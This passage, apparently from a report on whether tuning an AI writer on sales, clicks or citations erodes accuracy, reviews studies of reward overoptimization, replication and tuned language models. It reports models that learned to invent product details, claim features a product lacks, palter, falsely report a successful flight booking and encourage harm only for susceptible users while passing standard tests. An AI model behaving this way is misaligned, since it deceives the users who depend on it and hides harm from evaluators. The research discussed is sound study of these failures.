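In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as the distance grows. They used OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead, which they called the gold model. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

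The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. If *d* is the square root of the KL distance, these curves describe the gain in gold score:

Best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-*n* case, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on new data with 60,000.

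The curve fits the selection formula above. For the best of *n*, the selection strength *i* is roughly proportional to *d*, so a constant covariance would produce a straight line, α*d*. The β term bends the line down, which would happen if the covariance shrank and eventually turned negative as selection got stronger. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, because that was true of every answer in its training data, and then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

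Larger proxies and more training data delayed the harm, but proxies of any size hardly did better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A publisher that releases one book a month would struggle to collect that many useful comparisons of its own sales, while a network that releases 3,000 podcast episodes a week would have them almost immediately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in newer methods that tune a model on preferences without training a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

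Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They proved this for a simplified model, then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. Under the rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling by only about 40%, so an owner who wants to select much harder without doing damage would need vastly more data.

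A reward model trained on sales predicts sales imperfectly, which is the problem Gao and colleagues studied. Sales are also an imperfect guide to accuracy, and more sales data won't fix that. The experiments started from a better position, because the researchers had trained every proxy to agree with the gold model. Nobody designed sales to agree with accuracy, so optimising for sales could make a book less accurate from the start.

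### Citations and findings that failed to replicate

Evidence from human readers gives some idea of whether selecting for readership or citations raises or lowers accuracy. The evidence is most direct for citations, because scientists sometimes replicate a published experiment, meaning that they run it again to see whether they get the same result.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. It counted a paper as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That is a large gap, since papers in *Nature* and *Science* average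 around 40 citations a year.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of the later citations and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure to replicate, so the additional citations did not come mainly from people pointing it out. The citation gap did not close after the replication results came out. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would hold up, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may relax their standards for an interesting result, but they make no causal claim.

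Several objections to the study appeared on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, in the post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). Gelman noticed that the press release had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, questioned the division of papers into replicable and nonreplicable, since one failed replication does not prove that the original result was false. A commenter worried that if replicators prefer famous papers with surprising results, their sample will contain too many papers that are both highly cited and wrong. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had partly anticipated this, and chose the three projects because each picked its papers by objective criteria.

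Other fields and samples give different answers. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology, which would put the covariance near zero. In systems biology, where researchers build mathematical models of living things, the covariance seems to be positive. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 had 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30% more. This is probably because researchers who try to build on a published model discover whether it works. If so, selection would be better for the accuracy of a book of battery designs that engineers use than for that of a book of curious facts.

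Studies also disagree on whether citations respond when someone exposes a mistake. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) looked at critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020 and found no effect on the original papers' citations, even when a comment identified a substantial problem. With a drop of between zero and 14%, an owner who selects on citations would hardly notice that a book had been wrong.

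All these studies concern whether findings are true, not whether a text matches its sources. If the owner kept the versions of the writer that chose the most citable papers, the books could report every paper faithfully and still include more and more findings that don't hold. *A* would stay the same, and only a check on the papers themselves would reveal the decline.

### What people share and click

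Much larger samples are available for news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Vosoughi and colleagues relied on six fact-checking organisations to sort true stories from false ones, and the organisations agreed with one another on 95% to 98% of the classifications.

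Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones. The most successful 1% of false cascades, or chains of sharing, reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. People were 70% more likely to retweet false news than true news after the team controlled for many other factors. Fact-checkers may favour contested stories, so the team also had students label about 13,000 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had verified, and the results were nearly identical. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so humans probably caused the difference. People also found the false stories more novel, which fits the model of *h* and *e*, since anyone willing to invent can always produce something new.

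The effect is probably smaller for a publisher of science books. The difference was greatest for politics and smaller for science. Readers also have to pay for a book, whereas sharing a headline is free.

In both the citation and the Twitter studies, the popular items differ from the unpopular ones in many ways besides truth. A/B tests of headlines avoid this problem because the competing headlines belong to the same story, which makes these tests the closest human equivalent of choosing between drafts. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, by Robertson and colleagues, analysed a large archive of them from Upworthy, a site that pioneered clickbait. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, reports that in such tests adding negative words significantly increases the share of people who click, whatever the story is about. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*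 found a similar pattern in sharing.

If gloomy headlines get more clicks, selection on clicks will favour gloomy drafts regardless of what the papers conclude. A headline such as "Battery loses half its capacity in a year" may accurately report what a paper found. But even if every sentence matches its source, the book as a whole might leave out the encouraging results.

None of these studies measured the covariance for competing drafts of the same book, but their results make it hard to assume that it is well above zero. The citation results range from negative to positive depending on the field, the Twitter results are negative, and in the headline tests popularity had a cause unrelated to accuracy.

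### Decay that nobody intends

An owner who would never knowingly keep a prompt that made the books worse may still end up with worse books. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) explain why in *The natural selection of bad science*. Statisticians have complained for decades that studies in the behavioural sciences are too small to detect the effects being studied, but when Smaldino and McElreath examined 60 years of such studies, they found no improvement.

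They explain this with a computer simulation in which laboratories compete. Laboratories that put in less effort can test more hypotheses and publish more, but more of their discoveries are false. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one replaces it by copying, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot. Over many rounds, effort falls and false discoveries become more common because new laboratories copy low-effort ones more often. This happens even though no laboratory in the simulation cheats or decides to be careless.

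The same thing could happen to a publisher with fifty prompts for its AI writer. Every month the publisher replaces an old prompt with a slightly edited copy of the one that earned the most. One random edit removes an instruction to check each claim against the full paper. The AI writer finishes books sooner with that prompt, so more of them are on sale. Within a year or two most of the prompts could be descended from that one, and the publisher would have no record of deciding to stop checking.

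Other researchers have tested the simulation fairly thoroughly. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* reproduced the decline in 2018, then tested audits as a remedy. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rebuilt the model without the original authors' help. In 2023 Smaldino and McElreath corrected a coding error that had stopped laboratories' replication habits from affecting their success, and said that their conclusions were unaffected. The exact rule for which laboratories get copied seems not to matter much. The follow-up *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* tried a weaker form of selection and found results only marginally less dramatic.

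The simulation assumes that careless prompts leave more descendants, so it can't be evidence that they do. If careless books drew complaints and refunds quickly enough, careful prompts would leave more descendants and the books would improve. The simulation does show that once the covariance is negative, repeated copying will lower accuracy even if nobody wants it to.

### Readership, sales, citations and influence

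The metric determines how fast any of this can happen. The table gives rough judgements for a publisher like the one in the running example.

| Metric | Delay | Noise | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership, such as clicks and downloads | Minutes to days | Low with a large audience, though other events can shift it | Easy: a misleading title or an automated downloader raises the count |
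| Sales | Days to months | Moderate, because price, season and publicity also matter | Harder, since somebody has to pay, but discounts and bulk orders work |
| Citations | Years | High, because most works receive few | Moderate: authors can cite themselves and each other, but they must publish to do it |
| Influence on policy, practice or opinion | Years to decades | Very high, because most changes have many causes | Hard to fake the change itself, easy to claim credit for it |

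Random noise in *M* weakens the effect of selection on the books' accuracy, whether that effect is a gain or a loss. The noise leaves the covariance of *M* with accuracy unchanged but increases SD(*M*), and the formula divides by SD(*M*). If noise doubles the variance of the metric, the loss of 0.31 from the first example shrinks to 0.22, and the gain of 0.92 shrinks to 0.65.

Citation counts are noisy partly because most are small. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. A difference between three citations and six may mean nothing. Scientists' reasons for citing add more noise. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists mostly cite papers that help them persuade readers that their own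 work is valuable, and that relevance and validity are secondary.

A publisher that waited three years for citations could complete only three rounds of selection in a decade. With clicks, it could complete a round every day, so even a slightly negative covariance between clicks and accuracy could lower accuracy a little in each of thousands of rounds. A model trained on old records to predict citations would remove the wait, but it would also learn any preference for unreliable findings in those records.

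## Experiments that tuned language models on audience response

Citation counts, retweets and headline tests show which texts people rewarded in the past, but not what a language model would learn from the same rewards. Several research groups have tested this by tuning models on the reactions of an audience, usually a simulated one, and comparing the writing before and after. Most of these models are small and several generations old, so the direction of a change matters more than its exact size.

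### Specification gaming in text

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Suppose a publisher tunes the accuracy-only writer on predicted sales. The publisher hopes for a book that is just as faithful and sells better, but only predicted sales affect the score. The writer can raise its score by explaining the papers more clearly, which is acceptable, or by misleading people. Misleading people takes several forms, which need different checks.

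A false statement is the easiest to catch. If a paper reports that a battery kept 80% of its capacity after 500 charges and the book gives 90%, anyone who looks up the paper can see the mistake.

A slanted selection of facts is harder to catch. The book could report the 80% correctly and leave out that the same battery failed in hot weather. Each sentence would match its source, so a check like FutureHouse's, which checked statements one at a time, would find nothing wrong. The checker would have to read the whole paper to find what the book omitted.

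Manipulation means influencing people through a weakness, such as fear or loneliness, instead of giving them reasons. A book about battery fires could frighten anxious parents into buying the next volume even if all its facts were true and fairly chosen. To detect this, a checker would need to know something about the readers as well as the text.

A tuned model can also get worse without gaming anything, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts may make it more error-prone. A mistake counts as specification gaming only if it, or the tendency behind it, helps the score, so an experiment has to show this link.

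### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested models that, like the writer in the running example, worked from a source document and were told to stay faithful to it. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. Each task used 1,024 source documents for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

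GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character had a short biography from an existing collection. El and Zou's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two texts, wrote thoughts about them and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

The writers were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, freely available models with about 8 billion weights each. El and Zou tuned them in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts for each of a thousand sources, the audience votes on each pair, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the winning drafts. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote about the two drafts, so that it learns from their reasons as well as their votes.

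Each tuned model then competed against its untuned version on the new documents. The abstract reports gains in sales, vote share and engagement, but each figure is the tuned model's win rate minus the 50% that would be a tie. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that the tuned model's pitches won 56.3% of their contests. The simulated customers had to pick one of the two products and could not decline both, so a real shop with equally improved pitches might sell much more or hardly any more.

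El and Zou checked for harm by asking GPT-4o, a larger model, a question about each text. For "disinformation", the question was whether the text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the prompt. This test would count a correct figure from outside the prompt as disinformation but miss an invented quotation. The misrepresentation question covered unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. The populism question covered charged phrases such as "take back", which can slant a speech without making it false.

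| Measure, in % | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untuned | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won against the untuned model | 50 | 50.08 | 50.52 | 50 | 56.26 | 55.93 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | 50 | 52.41 | 53.04 | 50 | 54.16 | 54.87 |
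| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | 50 | 55.44 | 57.51 | 50 | 52.82 | 52.43 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Unwanted behaviour was more frequent after tuning in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Some of the unsupported details were small. One tuned pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description gave no material. A tuned post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, put the death toll at 80, but the figure in the article was "at least 78".

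The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama also received more likes after tuning, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The two models' rates ended up close together, so the simulated audience may have moved both towards a similar style. An editor commenting on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6%.

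The reported 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is even weaker evidence. It represents an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the probe three times, and the number of flagged pitches from the untuned Llama ranged from 18 to 26.

The abstract also pairs results from different trained models. For sales, it reports a 6.3% gain alongside a 14.0% rise in deception. The gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama after text feedback, when the sales gain was 5.9 points. For elections, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama after text feedback, but the accompanying rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, when the gain was only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen after text feedback. El and Zou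 kept the same pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Correct pairs would still show success and unwanted behaviour rising together in sales and elections, so the mismatch distorts the size of the trade-off more than its direction.

It is less clear whether the models gamed their objective. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between winning and unwanted behaviour in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on at most three versions of a model. Qwen's sales results also fit poorly with gaming, because its misrepresentation rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, yet it won almost no additional contests. Fine-tuning on its own drafts may have made the model less careful, regardless of what the audience preferred. A version tuned on randomly chosen drafts would have helped to settle this, but El and Zou compared the tuned models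 only with each other and with the untuned ones.

They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The tuned models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average, but election disinformation was flat on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Of the 20 rates, 13 rose, compared with 18 for the first audience.

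El and Zou also had people judge the output of one tuned model, Llama with text feedback on the sales task. Participants saw two descriptions of a product and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the tuned model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The comparisons came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, but El and Zou treated each choice as independent, so their p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty. The test also measured only appeal, because El and Zou did not ask participants whether the descriptions were true or tell them which details the model had invented.

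The result makes it harder to dismiss the simulated audience as an artefact, at least for sales pitches. The study also suggests that tuning on an audience's choices often adds a few unsupported claims per hundred texts, even when the prompt asks for fidelity, though with some models and audiences it reduces their number.

### Tuning for satisfied customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found far larger changes in a shopping assistant after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that tunes a model towards answers people rate highly. Here the tuning rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth.

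The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. The customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution. In each of 1,200 scenarios, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest of three products and made three versions of its table, with the feature the customer wanted listed as present, listed as absent or left blank. They recorded how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

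| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before tuning | Claimed the feature after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry is blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers were apparently satisfied when the assistant answered "yes". The tuned assistant was right more often when the feature existed and wrong much more often when it did not. The blank entry may be the most relevant case for a science writer, since papers often omit details readers want. A writer tuned to please might fill such gaps with whatever sounds best.

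The assistant had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also put the question to the model in multiple-choice form and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to the statement being true. They compared this with *y*, its claim to the customer, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. The index is close to 0 if the claims follow the probabilities and close to 1 if they have nothing to do with them. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it gave a high probability would also score close to 0, because consistent lying depends on the truth. Tuning raised the index by 0.285. The model's claims had become less dependent on information that it could still largely produce when asked another way. If the same happened to an AI writer, making it better at reading papers would not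 solve the problem.

Liang and colleagues also studied slanted selection, which they call paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant palters when it praises an investment fund's past returns but omits its high risks. After tuning, paltering in the shopping task rose by 57.8% and unverified claims, which have no evidence behind them, rose by 55.6%. Over the same period, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

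Paltering also did more damage after tuning to the people who relied on the assistant. Liang and colleagues scored the quality of each customer's final purchase, then estimated how much that score fell when an answer contained a given fault. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 before tuning to 0.89 after, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. A publisher that checked only for false sentences would miss paltering, which became the most harmful fault here.

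The figures on paltering are less reliable than those on product features, because it is much harder to judge whether a true sentence is misleading than whether a television has a certain resolution. A language model, o3-mini, did the labelling. It matched the majority view of people who labelled a sample in 70% to 90% of cases, but those people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

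The changes were also far smaller outside the shopping task. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, tuning increased each fault by about 8% to 10%. A writer tuned on the sales of battery books would therefore probably change most in its battery books and less in its other work. The shopping task also made deception unusually rewarding, since the customer could not look up the feature and rated the assistant before receiving the product. A book buyer is in a similar position when buying but has time to discover the deception later.

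### Misleading a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users to study manipulation. In each round, the users talked to a model and gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and an algorithm used these ratings to adjust the model's weights. The updated model then talked to more users. The main model tested was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and either another copy of it or GPT-4o-mini played the users. OpenAI later used thumbs data from real users in the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

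The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In one, the model tried to book a flight and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error, and the tuned model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. In a setting resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or act violently, because those users rewarded encouragement. In the other two, it nudged undecided users towards risky behaviour and agreed with extreme political views. The model had safety training and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

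Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harm, since it is unsurprising that a model learns to do this when every user rewards it. These users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The tuned model gave them harmful encouragement and continued to treat the other 98% properly. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so any consistent difference seems to have been enough for the model to tell them apart.

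Harm this narrow is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with susceptible users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model tuned with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before tuning.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the tuning data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of tuning often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the flight and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

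The main weakness of the study is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users would be enough, and cite concurrent research by Wen and colleagues in which tuned models misled real annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

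A book is poorly suited to this kind of targeting because every buyer gets the same text. The danger would be greater if a publisher had its AI write a different newsletter or sales message for each subscriber, based on what the publisher knew about them.

### Feedback that never reaches the weights

An owner can produce some of these effects without tuning a model. Liang and colleagues told several off-the-shelf models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A publisher that adds "and support our sales targets" to an AI writer's instructions would create a similar conflict.

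Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, examined what happens when a model is given feedback on its earlier work. In one of their examples, a language model tries to increase engagement on Twitter with its earlier tweets in its context. Its new tweets were more engaging but also more toxic, even though its weights hadn't changed.

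The accuracy-only writer would be in the same position if its owner put a sales dashboard in its context. Pan and colleagues point out that testing one text at a time would miss the problem, because it develops over repeated rounds of writing and feedback.

### Clicks from real people

The clearest commercial case is a language model that Meta tuned on clicks, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). When an advertiser types an ad on Facebook, the model suggests different wordings. The advertiser can use up to five versions, including the original, and Facebook's delivery system then favours those that perform best.

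Advertisers had long tested several human-written versions of an ad while keeping the picture and the target audience the same. From these records, the team made about 7 million pairs in which one text had drawn a higher share of clicks than the other, and trained a reward model to pick the winner. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They then tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to maximise

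*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL − α × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the prompt containing the advertiser's ad, *y* is the new version and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term penalises distance from the original model, measured by KL. The third penalises long ads, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The constants β and α set the weights of these penalties.

Even with these penalties, the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Training could reliably raise the predicted score, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small human comparison to help choose an earlier version of the model.

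Meta tested the tuned model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The 95% range for that increase is wide, from under 1% to about 13%. They also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8. A reward model that is barely better than guessing can therefore increase clicks if it is trained on enough data.

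Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and use of the tool, not whether the ads were true, so the study doesn't show what happened to accuracy. The other qualities they say future versions should balance against clicks are creativity, following the advertiser's instructions and variety across the platform. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran and would have had some reason to reject false claims about their own products, but nobody has that role in the running example. Clicks were a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to make a steady training signal.

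Researchers who work on headlines have mostly built models that predict which ones will succeed. *LOLA* (2024) used data from 17,618 headline tests with 3.7 million clicks and found that even the best fine-tuned models could not reliably pick the winner. Its method treats a model's prediction as if it came from a small group of earlier readers, then lets clicks from real readers outweigh it. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) trains a model on click records to judge whether a reader would click on a headline. The signal is weak because the median headline in its training data drew clicks from only 1.0% of the people who saw it. In *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best*, the start-up founder Kyle Corbitt trained a similar model on 114,000 stories to predict votes on the technology forum Hacker News. A developer could use any of these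 predictors as the reward for a program that writes titles.

*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) tuned one version of a language model on the most-liked comments under videos about climate change and another on randomly chosen comments, a kind of control that El and Zou lacked. The version tuned on popular comments had a predicted engagement of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for the other. Both figures are estimates based on how similar the generated comments were to real ones, so they don't show that viewers would have liked the generated comments.

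It may be possible to get more clicks without clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) includes a model that scores how strongly a headline relies on clickbait tactics. The model separated clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly, but the test was easy because the researchers had generated the clickbait from the same written list of tactics that the model learned from. A writer rewarded for evading the scorer could come up with tactics that are not on the list.

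### Long books and returning readers

None of these experiments involved a long factual text. The models wrote one-paragraph pitches, short posts, ads or chat replies, and the audience responded to the whole text. Someone buying a book has usually seen only the title, the description and perhaps a few pages. Tuning on sales might therefore change those parts and leave the rest of the book alone, or it could make the model write bolder claims throughout. The second outcome is a real possibility because a single sales figure for 100,000 words doesn't show which sentences led to the sales.

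None of the experiments followed real readers long enough for them to discover mistakes. Meta's test lasted ten weeks, but customers clicked before they knew whether the product was any good. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims because they can draw on outside knowledge, which the simulated users could not. An engineer who wastes a week because a book gave the wrong voltage may never buy from that publisher again. If enough readers behaved this way, tuning on renewals or repeat purchases could make books more accurate, but short experiments with simulated shoppers would not reveal this effect.

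A proper test would be expensive. It would need at least two copies of the same AI writer, one tuned on its real sales and one tuned on the same figures shuffled among the books, so that only the first could learn what readers wanted. Experts who didn't know which copy had written a book would check its statements and omissions. Suppose the error rate rose from WikiCrow's 13.5% to 15.5%, a change about as large as many of those El and Zou found. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the experts would have to grade about 4,900 statements from each copy, compared with the 375 that FutureHouse's experts graded in total.

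## Models trained to propose highly cited research

An owner who doesn't want to wait years for citations can train a model using the citations other people's papers have already received. Two research groups did this in 2026. Each trained one model to predict how highly a paper would be cited, then used its predictions to reward a second model for the research ideas it proposed.

The writer in the running example summarises research but doesn't propose any, so these experiments don't test it directly. But its owner could use the same method to choose topics, titles or drafts.

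### Predicting which paper wins

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure the impact of a paper *p* by the citations it can be expected to collect over all future years:

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations paper *p* receives in year *t*, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe an infinite sum, so the team used the citations each paper had received so far.

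The team made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same date, and one had at least eight more citations than the other and at least 30% more. Physics accounted for 83% of the pairs.

A language model then read the titles and abstracts of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which had more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights. Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge.

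The team tested the model on 1,000 pairs of papers that it had not seen in training. It had to judge each pair twice, with the papers in opposite order, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a commercial model without this training, scored 81.6%. The test was easier than ordinary forecasting, because the team used only pairs in which one paper led by at least 32 citations and by at least 50%.

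Some of this could have come from memory. In one printed example, the judge recalls that a software library has more than 10,000 citations. Tong and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers that appeared after the untrained model was released. Accuracy on those papers rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory cannot explain the improvement.

The judge might also have learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics. To check, the team made 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

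The judge could also tell which of two papers had drawn more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before training. Tong and colleagues note that this attention score does not measure scientific quality. The improvement suggests that the judge partly learned what gets a paper talked about.

### A tournament of ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. During training, it wrote eight proposals for each paper. Scientific Judge compared all 28 pairs of proposals, and each proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. Reinforcement learning then made Scientific Thinker more likely to write proposals like the winners.

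To measure the improvement, Tong and colleagues gave 200 new papers to the tuned model and its untuned version. Three large language models voted on which proposal in each pair would get more citations. The tuned model with 30 billion weights won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on another 200 papers published after those used in training.

Most of the gain did not depend on citation records. As a control, the team trained another copy of the model using an ordinary language model, with no citation training, as the judge. That copy won 73.0% of its contests in the first test and 70.5% in the second, where 50% would be a tie. Training against one language model's judgements produced ideas that other language models also preferred. Using citation records added 8.5 percentage points in the first test and 12.5 in the second.

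The voters also answered the same question that had determined the reward. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by showing that these three models judged 84.4% of pairs of real papers correctly. But the people who wrote those papers had done the research, and the voters may be less accurate on abstracts that a model has tuned to win the comparison. That would be an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

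Reward quality may also vary by field. The team trained Scientific Thinker with a smaller judge, which had 4 billion weights. Citation training raised that judge's accuracy on 160 pairs of biology preprints only from 53.1% to 56.3%, a difference of five pairs. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of the proposed ideas in an experiment, which is the largest gap in their evidence. None of the ideas became a paper in the study, so none could earn a citation.

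### Five classes of impact

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 into five classes instead of pairs. They based the classes on each paper's citations divided by its age in years. Papers in the lowest class had at most about a third of a citation a year, and those in the highest had at least 40.

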